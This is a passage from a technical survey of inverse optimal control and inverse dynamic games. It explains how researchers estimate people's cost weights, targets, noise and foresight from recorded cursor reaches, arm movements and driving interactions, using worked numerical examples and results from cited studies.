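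For comparison, they also ran a residual method on a trajectory they had first smoothed using the dynamics. Their first score for both methods was 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors, which is zero if the proportions are right. The second was the average distance between the cars' true positions and those predicted from the estimated weights.

Without noise, both methods recovered the weights even when the speeds were hidden. As the noise increased, the residual method got worse rapidly, especially when the speeds were hidden. Peters and colleagues could not compute an equilibrium for 104 of its 880 estimates (12%) with all the states measured, and for 218 (25%) with the speeds hidden, because the estimated games were so badly conditioned. The joint method had no such failures, and hiding the speeds made little difference to its results.

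In a second test, five cars shared a motorway, and each driver had a preferred lane and speed. Hiding the speeds barely affected the residual method's error in the weights but considerably increased its error in the positions. Some weights affect the cars' motion much more than others, and minimising the residual does not account for this. The joint method fits the measurements directly, so it prioritises the weights that matter for the motion.

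All these recordings came from exact equilibria of the model that Peters and colleagues then fitted, with errors of the kind their method assumes. The tests therefore show how well the method works with imperfect sensors, but not how well it works when drivers depart from an equilibrium.

An estimator is consistent if its estimate converges to the true value as the data accumulate. The residual method is not consistent when the measurements of the state are noisy, which is why it settled on 3.2 instead of 4 on the flat road. An analyst who knows the mean square of the sensor's errors can subtract it from the mean square of the measured offsets, and the method then gives 4.

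Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, apply a similar idea to nonlinear systems, including ones whose motion is partly random. They use the dynamics and the known distribution of the sensor's errors to estimate the moments of the true behaviour (averages of powers and products of the states and inputs). They then find the weights from these moments by convex optimisation, which cannot get stuck at a local optimum, and prove that the method is consistent.

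The proof assumes that there are many independent recordings, that errors do not depend on the motion, and that the recordings include every state the person has more than a negligible chance of visiting. Consistency describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so an analyst with 20 recordings cannot use it to estimate how far off the weights may be.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, the analyst does not need to know the distribution of the errors. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*, assume only that the errors average to zero, have a bounded variance, and are uncorrelated between moments and between recordings. Because the average of several optimal movements satisfies the same linear equations as each movement, they average the recordings to reduce the noise and then solve for the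 weights. They show that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many recordings.

The method needs several averages that remain different as the analyst adds recordings. If the analyst groups recordings at random, the averages all approach the same movement, and the differences between them shrink as fast as the noise. It is safer to group movements by where they began, using several starting places, and average each group.

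### A record of only part of the movement

Suppose the analyst records the person with (q, g) = (1, 4) for one second, and the cursor is still moving at 1.47 centimetres per second when the recording ends. If the task had also ended then, this last effort would have been pointless. The costate p would be zero, so the condition 2u + p = 0 would require the person to have stopped. An analyst who mistakes the end of the recording for the end of the task will therefore distort the weights to explain the remaining speed.

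Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations*, avoid this by treating the costate at the end of the recording as another unknown. It summarises everything the rest of the movement contributes to the optimality conditions, so the analyst does not need to know when the task ends. For a recording in discrete time steps, they eliminate all the earlier costates and obtain

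H (ω, λ)ᵀ = 0,

where ω is the list of weights and λ the final costate. They call H the recovery matrix and compute it from the recorded states and inputs, the basis functions and the dynamics. With r basis functions and n state variables, the weights are unique up to scale if H has rank r + n − 1.

Each time step adds m rows to H, one for each input, so the recording must contain at least (r + n − 1)/m steps. For the cursor, q(x − g)² equals qx² − 2qgx plus a constant, so there are three weights to find (r = 3), on x², x and u². With one state variable (n = 1) and one input (m = 1), the analyst needs at least three steps.

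Jin and colleagues compared their method with a residual method in an exact simulation with two state variables, one input and 100 time steps. The true weights were 0.507 and 0.845 on the squares of the two state variables and 0.169 on effort. Most of the informative movement came in the first 10 steps. The residual method needed 25 steps to find the right weights when the recording began at step 1, and 60 when the recording began at step 3. When the recording began at step 6 or later, the residual method converged to 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 and stayed there until the data reached the end of the task. From the negative weight, an analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent preferred large values of the second state variable.

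The method with the unknown costate found the correct weights after about 20 steps wherever the recording began, although the lower bound for this problem is four steps. In one of the late recordings, its estimates still fluctuated slightly. The system had almost come to rest by then, and rounding errors were no longer negligible relative to its motion.

The recovery matrix can also help the analyst check the basis functions. If they leave out something the person cares about, the matrix's rank is likely to rise to r + n as the recording gets longer, and then only all-zero weights solve the equation. If several combinations of the basis functions explain the movement equally well, the rank stays below r + n − 1 however long the recording lasts. Measurement errors make this test less reliable because they tend to raise the rank, so Jin and colleagues compare the matrix's two smallest singular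 values, which measure how close it comes to mapping some vector to zero. If the smallest is far below the next one, a single set of weights stands out.

In 2023, Peters and colleagues extended their joint method to interactions still in progress. The method fits the measurements up to the present but applies the dynamics and the optimality conditions to the whole game, so the estimated trajectory also predicts future steps. They tested it on the two cars again, with the speeds hidden and a noise level of 0.05. The method had to estimate the weights and predict the next 10 steps from the first 5 to 15 steps of a 25-step game. It predicted better from 5 steps than the residual method did from 15, though it took longer to compute.

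In one of these recordings, a driver turned left early to avoid meeting the other car further on. The joint method attributed the turn to a moderate dislike of being close to other cars, which would matter only later. The residual method treated the recording as the whole game, so it could explain the turn only with an extreme dislike of being close. It therefore predicted that the cars would quickly drive away from each other.

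In this test, the joint method was given both drivers' destinations and the length of the game. Neither is usually available in traffic. For the motorway, Peters and colleagues replaced the full game with a moving window that covers the last 5 seconds and the next 10. They demonstrated this version on one simulated drive, where its predictions were accurate.

### Unknown targets

The cursor's cost, qx² − 2qgx, has the form qx² + wx, where the weight w = −2qg contains the unknown target g. The analyst can estimate q and w from linear equations and then calculate the target as g = −w/(2q).

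Li and colleagues do this for any number of state variables in tasks with a fixed duration. In these tasks, the best gain changes from one step to the next, so the person follows a different straight line at each step. Each recording gives one point on each line, so two recordings that start in different places are enough to find the lines. With n state variables, they require at least n + 1 sufficiently different recordings, so a car described by its offset and sideways speed would need three. Fewer may be enough in some cases, since the lines at different steps all come from the same cost function.

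If the analyst also knows the dynamics and the duration, and some technical conditions hold, the recordings determine the weights up to scale. They also determine the target, except for any part that doesn't affect the cost. For example, a driver who puts no weight on sideways speed has no preference about it, so the model can use any target sideways speed without changing the cost.

When a person cares less about reaching a target exactly, the weight q is smaller and the analyst can locate the target less precisely. An error of 0.1 in w shifts the estimated target by 0.05 cm if q is 1, but by 0.5 cm if q is 0.1.

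Li and colleagues also assume that the target is the same in every recording. Suppose a person with q = 1 aims for 2 cm in half the recordings and for 4 cm in the other half. If each average contains equal numbers of both kinds, it will look exactly like a movement towards 3 cm, which was never the person's target.

### Goals that the situation never brings into play

A driver alone on an empty road may prefer to stay 10 metres from other cars, or 50. Both preferences lead to the same drive, so even an analyst who measured every state and input perfectly could not infer the preferred distance from it.

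In the simulations by Mehrdad and colleagues of a point moving among obstacles, one ingredient of the cost is zero as long as the point stays outside a margin around the obstacle. If the recorded movement never enters the margin or touches its edge, the ingredient and its slope are zero at every moment. The corresponding column of the recovery matrix then contains only zeros, so any weight on the obstacle solves the equation. Longer recordings of the same kind only add more zeros.

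An estimation program may still print a number for that weight. The algorithm used in those simulations starts every weight at 0.01 and penalises changes, so if neither the recorded movement nor any of the computed alternatives came near the obstacle, the weight would stay at 0.01. Someone reading the output could easily conclude, wrongly, that the person hardly minds obstacles.

Other formulas for the same preference appear to avoid the problem. Peters and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the squared distance between two cars, which never levels off. At a distance of d metres, its slope has magnitude 2/d, which is 0.4 at 5 metres and 0.02 at 100 metres. In the model, a driver therefore gives way very slightly even to a car 100 metres away, and an analyst with exact data could compute the weight from that response. But using this weight to predict what the driver does at 5 metres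 would be risky, because the prediction depends on the logarithm being right over the whole range.

People can reveal a preference before the relevant situation arises, because they plan ahead. The driver who turned left early showed a dislike of being close to the other car while it was still some way off. To use such evidence, the analyst has to know what the driver expects to encounter, which depends on what the driver can see.

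### Point estimates and posterior distributions

Most of these methods return a point estimate, which is a single list of weights. A Bayesian analysis instead returns a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible cost function given the data. The posterior combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes how probable the analyst considered each cost function beforehand.

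Suppose an analyst is sure that the person with the joystick has either (q, g) = (1, 4) or (4, 2), and considers both equally probable. After 0.1 seconds, a sensor with a standard error of 0.05 cm puts the cursor at 0.39 cm. This reading is slightly more probable under (1, 4), so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the target is 4 cm. The posterior probabilities, 53% for 4 cm and 47% for 2 cm, show that the reading barely favours either target. If another reading puts the cursor at 2.5 cm after one second, the probability of (1, 4) rises to practically 100%.

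If the analyst could measure only the speed at the first instant, the posterior would stay at 50% each, however often the person repeated the movement. More data of the same kind narrow the posterior when they determine a goal poorly, but if they cannot identify it at all, the posterior continues to reflect the prior. For the driver on the empty road, the posterior for the preferred distance would be the same as the prior, provided the analyst considered this preference unrelated to the ones that did affect the drive.

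The probabilities also depend on which cost functions the analyst allows. If the analyst allows only targets of 2 cm and 4 cm, their probabilities will add up to 100% even if the person wanted to stop at 3 cm.

In a game, the analyst would normally have to compute an equilibrium for many possible cost functions to find the posterior. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (2024) moves this work to a training phase. The method uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, connected by a short list of numbers called the latent variables. The encoder converts an observed interaction into a normal distribution over the latent variables. The decoder converts values of these variables into parameters of the game, such as the players' cost weights, and a game solver computes the resulting equilibrium.

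Training adjusts both networks so that the resulting equilibria account for recorded interactions. After training, the analyst can sample from the posterior by running the two networks, without solving any more games. The samples are approximate because the true distribution over the latent variables may not be normal.

The prior also comes from the training data. If the latent variables are sampled without conditioning on an observation, the decoder produces the range of cost functions learned from that data. For a driver on an empty road, the method could then estimate how preferred distances from other vehicles vary among the training drivers. This would be useful information about drivers in general, but it would reveal nothing specific to this one. If the training drivers had never encountered traffic either, their behaviour would provide no basis for the estimated range.

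*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) extends the approach to camera images. The networks learn from recorded interactions without labels for the players' objectives. In simulated motion planning, the paper reports safer decisions with the full posterior than with maximum-likelihood point estimates. Images are most useful when another agent has just appeared and has little or no recorded behaviour. For instance, a car's lit indicator might suggest a turn before the car moves sideways, as long as indicators signalled turns in the training data.

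## Separating what a person wants from what they perceive and believe

In the joystick example, the person knew exactly where the cursor was, and only the analyst had incomplete information. Real people see imperfectly, move imprecisely and sometimes misunderstand the machine they are using. Any of these can make their movements look cautious, just as a dislike of effort can.

### Four explanations for one movement

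Suppose the cursor jumps sideways by a distance x, and the person makes one quick movement u to bring it back. Jumps to the left and right are equally common, and they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The person minimises the expected value of

(x + u)² + r u²,

where x + u is the offset that remains and r is the weight on effort. The best movement is u = −x/(1 + r). If r = 0.25, the person answers a 10 mm jump with a movement of 8 mm.

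Someone who does not mind effort could aim to move the same distance because their muscles are noisy. If random variation in their movements has a standard deviation of half the intended distance u, it adds 0.25u² to the expected squared offset. This equals the effort term, so the person again aims to move 8 mm.

Poor vision has a similar effect. Suppose the person sees each jump with a random error of 5 mm. Large jumps are rarer than small ones, so a jump that looks large is probably smaller than it looks, and the best estimate is 10²/(10² + 5²) = 0.8 times its apparent size. After a jump of 10 mm, the person moves 8 mm on average.

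A person who sees and moves accurately may believe that an assistant will remove a fifth of a 10 mm offset. If the assistant is switched off, the person moves the cursor 8 mm and leaves it 2 mm short.

When all four influences are present, the average movement is

u = −g(1 − b)x / (1 + r + σ²),

where g is the share of the reading that the person trusts, b the share of the offset they leave to the assistant, and σ the size of the motor error relative to the intended movement. An average of 8 mm gives one equation for four unknowns.

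Repeating the same jump only narrows the four explanations to two. The person who dislikes effort and the person who expects help both move exactly 8 mm every time. The other two people's movements vary, following the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 mm. A designer would want to know which explanation is right, because they call for different remedies. Taking over some of the work would suit the person who dislikes effort, but the one with poor vision needs a better display, and the one who expects help only needs to be told that the assistant is off.

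### Acting on an estimate

A longer movement gives the person time to look again and correct. The standard model describes this with four equations, which for one state variable and discrete time steps are

x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + σ u_t ε_t

y_t = x_t + ω w_t + δ x_t v_t

x̂_{t+1} = a x̂_t + u_t + g_t(y_t − x̂_t)

u_t = −k_t x̂_t,

where ε, w and v are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The first equation moves the state and adds a motor error proportional to the input. The second gives the person's sensory reading y, which has one error of constant size and another that grows with the state. In the third, the person predicts the next state and corrects the prediction by a fraction g_t of the difference between what they sensed and what they expected. The last equation applies the feedback gain to the estimate x̂, because the person has no access to x itself.

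Signal-dependent noise is error that grows with the input or the state. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, take both kinds from research on human movement. Movement variability grows in proportion to the control signal, and sensory uncertainty grows in proportion to the stimulus (Weber's law). They use a version of Emanuel Todorov's 2005 model.

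Without signal-dependent noise, the model reduces to the linear-quadratic Gaussian model, in which the best feedback gain does not depend on how noisy the senses or muscles are. *Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise in this model does not change the average movement, as long as the person's initial estimate is right on average. Poor vision can therefore explain a weak reaction to an unexpected jump, but not a slow reach from a starting point the person knows. Signal-dependent noise does change the average movement, because a person with noisy muscles is more accurate when they move more gently.

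It also makes the calculation harder, because the best feedback gains and the best way to estimate the state now depend on each other. Todorov's method updates them in turn until they converge, and the result is only approximately optimal. *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (Karg, Hess and colleagues, 2023) describes the exact solution for a person with incomplete information as an open question. An analyst who uses this model therefore looks for costs that would make the behaviour optimal within a restricted class of strategies.

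### The likelihood of a movement when the estimate is hidden

The observer records x but not x̂, the person's estimate of it. This makes the likelihood hard to compute, because the person's next control input depends on everything they have sensed so far, and the current position does not summarise that history. Schultheis and colleagues solve this by keeping a running probability distribution over what the person currently believes.

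For example, the person with poor vision might also have a motor error with a standard deviation of 3 mm, regardless of the size of the movement. After a 10 mm jump, the observer expects the person's estimate to be about 8 mm, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. The observer therefore predicts a movement of about 8 mm, with a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 mm.

Suppose the person moves 13 mm. The probability density of 13 mm under this prediction is the step's contribution to the likelihood. The observer also uses the movement to infer the person's estimate. Vision accounts for 16/25 of the variance in the prediction, so the observer attributes that share of the unexpected 5 mm to a misjudged jump. The person probably thought the cursor was 8 + 0.64 × 5 = 11.2 mm away, with a standard deviation of 2.4 mm. The observer carries this updated distribution into the next step and repeats the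 calculation.

The observer multiplies the contributions of all the steps to get the likelihood of the recording for one guess at the parameters, then tries other guesses and keeps the one with the highest likelihood. A single movement is weak evidence about the parameters. For example, if the person had perfect vision, the predicted movement would be 10 mm with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and 13 mm would be even more probable than before.

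Signal-dependent noise complicates each step because it multiplies a random error by an input that is itself uncertain to the observer, and the product is not normally distributed. Schultheis and colleagues approximate this product with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. They also allow for an observer whose own measurements are noisy or incomplete by tracking the true state and the person's estimate together. Every new guess at the costs requires new feedback gains, so the method is nested like a bilevel search, but it maximises a likelihood instead of comparing trajectories.

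### Simulated reaches and one monkey

Schultheis and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated one-joint arm that had to bring its hand to a target. They estimated the cost weights on effort, the hand's final speed and its final acceleration. Estimates from 100 simulated reaches were typically within a few per cent of the true weights.

They then repeated the estimation with a model that left out signal-dependent noise. The error, measured on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.027 to 1.766, so the weights were wrong by at least a factor of five. Adding constant noise with the right average size reduced the error only to 0.702. The simulated agent's costs were the same throughout, so this is direct evidence that a wrong model of someone's muscles can lead to a wrong conclusion about what they want.

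In another simulation, the observer saw only the hand's position in 20 reaches, but reconstructed the agent's beliefs about its position, speed and acceleration fairly accurately. The method also recovered an effort weight from simulated eye movements, with a few outliers, and two effort weights from 2,000 randomly generated problems.

The paper's only real movement data came from an earlier experiment in which one rhesus monkey reached from a central point to surrounding targets and held its hand there for a reward. Simulations with the estimated weights looked much like the monkey's reaches, but the comparison was visual, and nobody had independently measured the monkey's costs.

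In all these tests, Schultheis and colleagues estimated only the costs and took the noise levels as given. They argue that researchers usually understand the costs least and often have quite accurate models of a subject's noise. Researchers could in principle use the same likelihood to estimate the noise too, but these results do not show how accurate those estimates would be.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to systems such as a pendulum, in which the effect of an input changes with the state. The method approximates the dynamics with linear equations around a planned movement and again tracks the distribution of the agent's beliefs. The observer does not need to record the inputs, which in an experiment may be muscle activations that are hard to measure.

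The unknown parameters can now include the noise in the agent's senses and the agent's own model of the dynamics. For the person who wrongly expects help, the analyst could subtract b x̂_t from the predicted next state in the third equation, leave the true dynamics unchanged, and estimate b along with the costs. The likelihood can include both b and r, but the analyst can estimate them separately only if they affect the data differently.

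### Fitting a movement without recovering the noise

In 2022, Karg and colleagues tried to estimate costs and noise together, using a simulated hand that moved 10 cm sideways and 10 cm forwards in about 0.4 seconds. They compared the average and variance of the hand's position and speed with those predicted by each guess at the costs and noise. The algorithm searched for the best costs with the noise fixed, then for the best noise with the costs fixed, and repeated this three times.

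With signal-dependent noise, the estimated model accounted for at least 96.5% of the variation in every average and variance, and for more than 99% in nearly all of them, even though some of its estimated parameters were far from their true values. The simulated person sensed the sideways position of their hand with an error of 2 cm, but the algorithm estimated this error at nearly 14 metres, 685 times the true value. It estimated the error for the forward position at about 10 metres. The estimated weight on sideways speed at the end of the reach, relative to the weight on final sideways position, was almost five times its true value.

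A person whose visual error was 14 metres would ignore what they saw. In a short reach from a known starting point, their hand would still move almost as it would if they saw well, because they can rely on their prediction of where the hand should be and on their other senses. Karg and colleagues likewise attribute the poor estimates to the way the person's internal estimate compensates for noisy readings.

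The algorithm did recover the strength of the signal-dependent motor noise to within 3%, since this noise directly affects how much the hand's path varies. In the simpler model without signal-dependent noise, it also recovered the weights on final position, final speed and effort to within 7%, once Karg and colleagues scaled the sideways and forward directions separately. It was again least accurate on the sensory parameters, with one error of more than 2,000%.

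Karg and colleagues computed the averages and variances to be matched directly from the true model, so too few repetitions cannot explain these errors. A more exact search might have found better values. But with real data, sampling errors would easily mask the small differences in fit between a 2 cm error and a 14-metre one.

The 2023 algorithm makes the search faster and more reliable. It draws many random starting guesses for the 24 parameters, 8 for costs and 16 for noise, and runs a local search from the promising ones, skipping any guess near a better one already tried or near an optimum already found. Under some assumptions about the shape of the search problem, the probability of finding the best fit approaches 1 as the number of guesses grows. On the same simulated reach, the new algorithm was nearly 33 times as fast as the old one, which had taken almost a day.

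Karg and colleagues prove convergence to parameters that reproduce the averages and variances as well as possible, but those parameters need not be the person's own. The guarantee is more useful for testing the model. If even the best fit to someone's movements is poor, either there are too few recordings or the model does not describe that person. Both papers report tests only on simulated hands, and the earlier one proposes using real human measurements next.

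### Noise in games

Adding a second agent gives the analyst more noise to explain. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games*, published in December 2025, estimates each player's feedback gains and cost weights for a game of fixed length, and then the size of the random disturbances acting on the system. For the shared car, the analyst would take each recorded change in the offset and subtract the part that the dynamics and the two inputs explain:

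Δx − (ax + u_D + u_A)Δt.

The variance of the residuals gives the noise level. This noise does not grow with the state or the inputs, so it does not affect the players' best strategies. The analyst can therefore estimate the weights as if there were no noise.

*Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* tests the method on 20 simulated recordings of a game with two players and two state variables. When the method used 20 time points from each recording, the largest error in the average state was about 0.2% of the peak, and the largest error in its variance was 11%. Using 100 time points reduced these errors to 0.03% and 1.7%. Using 500 hardly changed the error in the variance, so reducing it further would probably take more recordings.

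These figures measure how well the estimates reproduce the behaviour. For the weights to be unique, each player must also have at least as many independent inputs as there are state variables. Both simulated players had two inputs, but a driver who controls a car's offset and sideways speed with a steering wheel has only one input for two state variables.

The players are also assumed to see the state exactly, so the estimated noise is attributed to the car or the road, not to anyone's perception. An analyst who made the same assumption about the person with poor vision in the cursor task would conclude from the measured gain of 0.8 that r = 0.25. In a shared car, the same mistake would make a driver who sees the lane badly seem to care little about staying in it. Günther and colleagues also assume exact perception when they derive the solution set for noise that grows with the players' inputs.

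### When costs and perception can be told apart

Straub and colleagues claim that their method can disentangle perceptual uncertainty from behavioural costs, which seems to conflict with the 14-metre estimate. Differences between the tasks may explain this. They demonstrate the claim in the light-dark domain, a standard planning problem in which an agent senses its position accurately only near a light. An agent that sees badly in the dark may go to the light before heading for its target. The detour takes effort but makes the rest of the journey more accurate. The agent's path therefore depends on both its costs and its eyesight, whereas eyesight hardly affected the path in the short reach.

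The jumping cursor shows which changes to a task would help separate what a person wants from what they perceive and believe. The table gives the average movement in millimetres, followed by its standard deviation, for the four people who all move 8 mm on average after a 10 mm jump. The jump is 10 mm in every column of results except the first.

| Why the person moves 8 mm | 20 mm jump | Errors count double | Half the visual error | Person learns that the assistant is off |
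|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes effort | 16 ± 0 | 8.9 ± 0 | 8 ± 0 | 8 ± 0 |
| Noisy muscles | 16 ± 8 | 8 ± 4 | 8 ± 4 | 8 ± 4 |
| Poor vision | 16 ± 4 | 8 ± 4 | 9.4 ± 2.4 | 8 ± 4 |
| Expects help | 16 ± 0 | 8 ± 0 | 8 ± 0 | 10 ± 0 |

Larger jumps distinguish noisy muscles from poor vision, because only the motor error grows with the movement. A bonus for accuracy changes the behaviour of the person who dislikes effort, a sharper display helps the person with poor vision, and correct information about the assistant changes the behaviour only of the person who was wrong about it. Practice might also reveal the wrong belief, since that person would notice that the cursor keeps stopping short and adjust. The person who dislikes effort would also keep stopping short, but would have no reason to change.

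These comparisons work only if each change affects one thing. A bonus for accuracy might also make the person look more carefully, and the analyst would then mistake some of the improvement in vision for a change in how the person trades off error against effort.

The calculation also assumes that people know how reliable their senses are and what to expect from the task. Suppose a person with a visual error of 5 mm doesn't mind effort, but wrongly believes that the jumps have a standard deviation of 5 mm instead of 10 mm. They estimate each jump as only half of what they see, so they move 5 mm on average after a 10 mm jump. An analyst who has measured their eyesight correctly, but assumes that they know the true standard deviation of the jumps, would expect them to estimate each jump as 0.8 of what they see, and would attribute the rest of the shortfall to an effort weight of 0.6. The analyst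 could not detect this mistake from the scatter of the movements, because both explanations predict a standard deviation of 2.5 mm.

A separate vision test could therefore rule out some explanations, but the analyst would also need evidence of what the person expects. The analyst could ask them to guess the size of the next jump, or watch how their responses change with experience. Straub and colleagues' method could estimate these expectations along with its other unknown parameters, but the analyst must first specify what form they take. If the model has no parameter for a mistaken belief, the effects of that belief will show up in the estimates of other parameters, and the cost weights are often the only ones left.

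## When people are not the optimisers the model assumes

A model of a driver can be wrong in ways other than leaving out a mistaken belief. Its basis functions may cover only the offset and the steering effort, when the driver also wants a smooth ride for a passenger. It may also misdescribe how the driver chooses, for example by computing the best steering over an unlimited future for someone who looks two seconds ahead. In a shared car, the equilibrium concept may be wrong too, if the analyst treats the driver's steering as the best response to an assistant the driver first used yesterday.

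Any of these errors can produce a poor fit, or a good fit with the wrong weights, so the analyst can rarely tell from the fit alone which error they have made.

### Two people steering robots past each other

Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods*, tested a game model on people. Four pairs of participants used game controllers to drive simulated robots, one each, to targets at least two metres away. The robots' direct routes crossed, and the participants had five seconds to reach their targets and were not allowed to talk. Each pair made 10 practice crossings to get used to each other and then 10 recorded ones. In 26 of the 40 recorded crossings, both robots reached their targets without colliding.

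The model used eight basis functions for each person. Four measured effort and squared distance from the target in each of the two directions of movement. Two grew as the robots approached each other, and two penalised missing the target at the end. The model also assumed an open-loop Nash equilibrium.

Karg and colleagues estimated the weights for each crossing twice, once by minimising the optimality residual and once by a bilevel search. They then computed the equilibrium for each set of weights and compared it with the recording. Their trajectory error is the sum of the differences at all recorded moments, each divided by the variable's peak.

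Karg and colleagues could not compute any equilibrium from the residual-based weights in 19 of the 26 crossings. In the crossing that the model fitted best, the residual-based weights gave an error of 353 and the bilevel weights gave 250. In another, the errors were 5 × 10¹⁶ and 602. They write that the errors differ by at least a factor of ten in all but one crossing, but two of their published pairs, 1,200 against 258 and 1,300 against 270, differ by a factor of about five. The residual method took 0.55 seconds on average, while the bilevel search took about 73 minutes on a 16-core processor.

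Even the bilevel search described the participants' control signals poorly. Its errors ranged from 250 to 777, whereas an error of about 13 was enough for a match when the model had generated the movements. The participants' speeds rose and fell several times during a crossing, which the model cannot account for because it gives each person a single target. Karg and colleagues suggest that people steered towards a series of intermediate targets, chosen as they watched the other robot. One participant first drove to a point well off the direct route and so avoided the other robot completely.

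The model predicted paths much better than speeds. In three of the four pairs, the predicted paths followed the recorded ones closely or at least showed the same trend. Some of the remaining error arose because one person started later than the other, and the model has no reaction times. Karg and colleagues conclude that the model does not describe how people avoid collisions, but might still be good enough for a robot that only needs to plan a path around people.

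The study attributes the failure mainly to the assumption of a single target and does not question the equilibrium concept. But people who choose a new target after watching the other robot also violate the open-loop equilibrium's assumption that they follow a plan fixed in advance. Because the study tried no other kind of equilibrium, it cannot separate the errors caused by these two assumptions.

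The comparison also favoured the model. Two robots can often pass each other on either side, so the game tends to have mirror-image equilibria. Karg and colleagues looked for a second equilibrium by mirroring the first and kept whichever was closer to the recording. A robot predicting a crossing in advance would have no recording to guide that choice.

### When a small residual can be trusted

Karg and colleagues call the residual trustworthy if the weights that minimise it also minimise the trajectory error. They prove that this holds only if the optimality conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, the analyst knows basis functions that can reproduce the behaviour exactly, and the analyst rules out the all-zero weights.

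The first requirement failed in Karg and colleagues' own model. They had rewritten the penalties on the final position as part of the running cost, and after this change a movement could satisfy the optimality conditions without being optimal. On movements generated by the model itself, the estimated weights had a residual of only 10⁻⁷ but a trajectory error of about 2,800. The correct weights would have brought that error close to zero. Requiring the weights on the final position to be at least 500 reduced the error to 12.6, and they kept this constraint for the real crossings.

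For the second requirement, they simulated a single agent that starts one unit from its target and moves towards it, minimising a weighted sum of squared effort, position and speed. They then removed position from the basis functions. The weights that gave the smallest residual were now clearly different from those that gave the smallest trajectory error, and the movements produced by the two sets of weights did not follow similar trends.

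A residual method therefore cannot validate a proposed set of basis functions. If the estimated weights predict badly, other weights on the same functions might still predict well, so the analyst cannot reject the set. Adding more functions may not help, because minimising the residual may still not find the weights that fit. The analyst also cannot use the residual to test the basis functions, because trusting the residual requires already knowing the right ones. Karg and colleagues prove this for methods based on the minimum principle and strongly suspect that it holds for all residual methods.

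Karg and colleagues still see a use for the residual method once a bilevel search has found the best-fitting basis functions. The residual method could then estimate the weights for a new person, or track changes in one person, in under a second. In a simulation with the right basis functions and noisy data, the two methods produced nearly identical movements. However, when Karg and colleagues plotted the two methods' errors, they varied only one weight and held everything else at its true value, which is an easier problem than the one an analyst faces.

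The residual method would still be sensitive to noise even if the basis functions were validated first, so Bečanović and colleagues advise against using it on human movement. Their constrained method minimises the trajectory error directly, so a small value means a close fit. If it saved the same proportion of time here as it did on their simulated arm, it would reduce the 73 minutes for a robot crossing to about five, but they did not test it on a game or on real people.

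Bečanović and colleagues also describe a 2023 method by Colombel, Daney and Charpillet that combines the two approaches. It first finds a movement close to the recorded one that is optimal under some set of weights, then uses the residual to find those weights. The distance between the two movements indicates how closely the chosen basis functions can fit the recorded movement at best. However, the first step is slow and limits the method to movements that a low-degree polynomial can describe.

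### Random mistakes

Better basis functions will not help if the person does not minimise the cost in the first place. The most common alternative to perfect optimisation is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an input u is proportional to

e^(−βQ(u)),

where Q(u) is the total cost if the person applies u now and acts optimally afterwards. Cheap mistakes are common in this model and expensive ones are rare. The new parameter β sets how rare: at β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect optimiser.

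In the jumping-cursor task, the cost is (x + u)² + r u². Noisy rationality then predicts normally distributed movements with mean −x/(1 + r) and variance 1/(2β(1 + r)). The average movement determines r, and the scatter then determines β. β can be recovered only because the weight on the remaining offset is fixed at 1. If the overall scale of the costs were free, doubling all of them and halving β would predict the same behaviour.

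The model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so fitting it to two people who don't mind effort at all makes both appear to dislike it. For the person with poor vision, whose movements after a 10 mm jump average 8 mm with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the fit gives r = 0.25 and β = 0.025, which describes someone who dislikes effort and is a little careless. The person who wrongly expects help moves exactly 8 mm every time, so the fit describes someone who dislikes effort and is perfectly careful.

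### Limited foresight

A person may also choose well but consider only the near future. One way to model this is a planning window of fixed length, which adds the length of the window as an unknown. Another is to discount later costs. If a driver multiplies costs t seconds away by e^(−ρt), the formula for the one-state car becomes

q = k² − 2ak + ρk,

with the weight on effort set to 1. A larger ρ means a more short-sighted driver. On the flat road, where a = 0, a driver with a gain of 2 could have q = 4 and full foresight, or q = 6 and ρ = 1. The short-sighted driver minds the offset more, but ignores part of the benefit of correcting it.

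Discounting has exactly the same effect on the gain as reducing the slope a by ρ/2, so no amount of data from one road can separate q from ρ, but adding data from a second road can. On the steep road, where a = 1, the first driver would steer with a gain of 3.24 and the second with a gain of 3, if neither driver has changed.

Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, give each agent in a game a discount factor γ and multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ. They estimate γ together with the other unknown parameters of the cost. For each guess at these parameters, their algorithm computes an open-loop equilibrium, compares it with noisy measurements, and adjusts them all in the direction that reduces the mismatch.

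One example is a busy junction, where a far-sighted driver slows down earlier than a short-sighted one. A robot that misjudges a driver's foresight may swerve unnecessarily. A driver might also slow down late because they don't mind being close to others. Their braking at the end of the approach can help distinguish the two explanations, because a short-sighted driver who does mind will brake hard at the last moment.

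Armstrong and colleagues report trajectory errors on average more than 33% lower than those of existing methods, in experiments with simulated delivery robots, recordings of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and realistic simulators. Their model had one more parameter to adjust per agent, and its closer match to the paths does not show that people actually use the discount factors it inferred.

### Level-k reasoning

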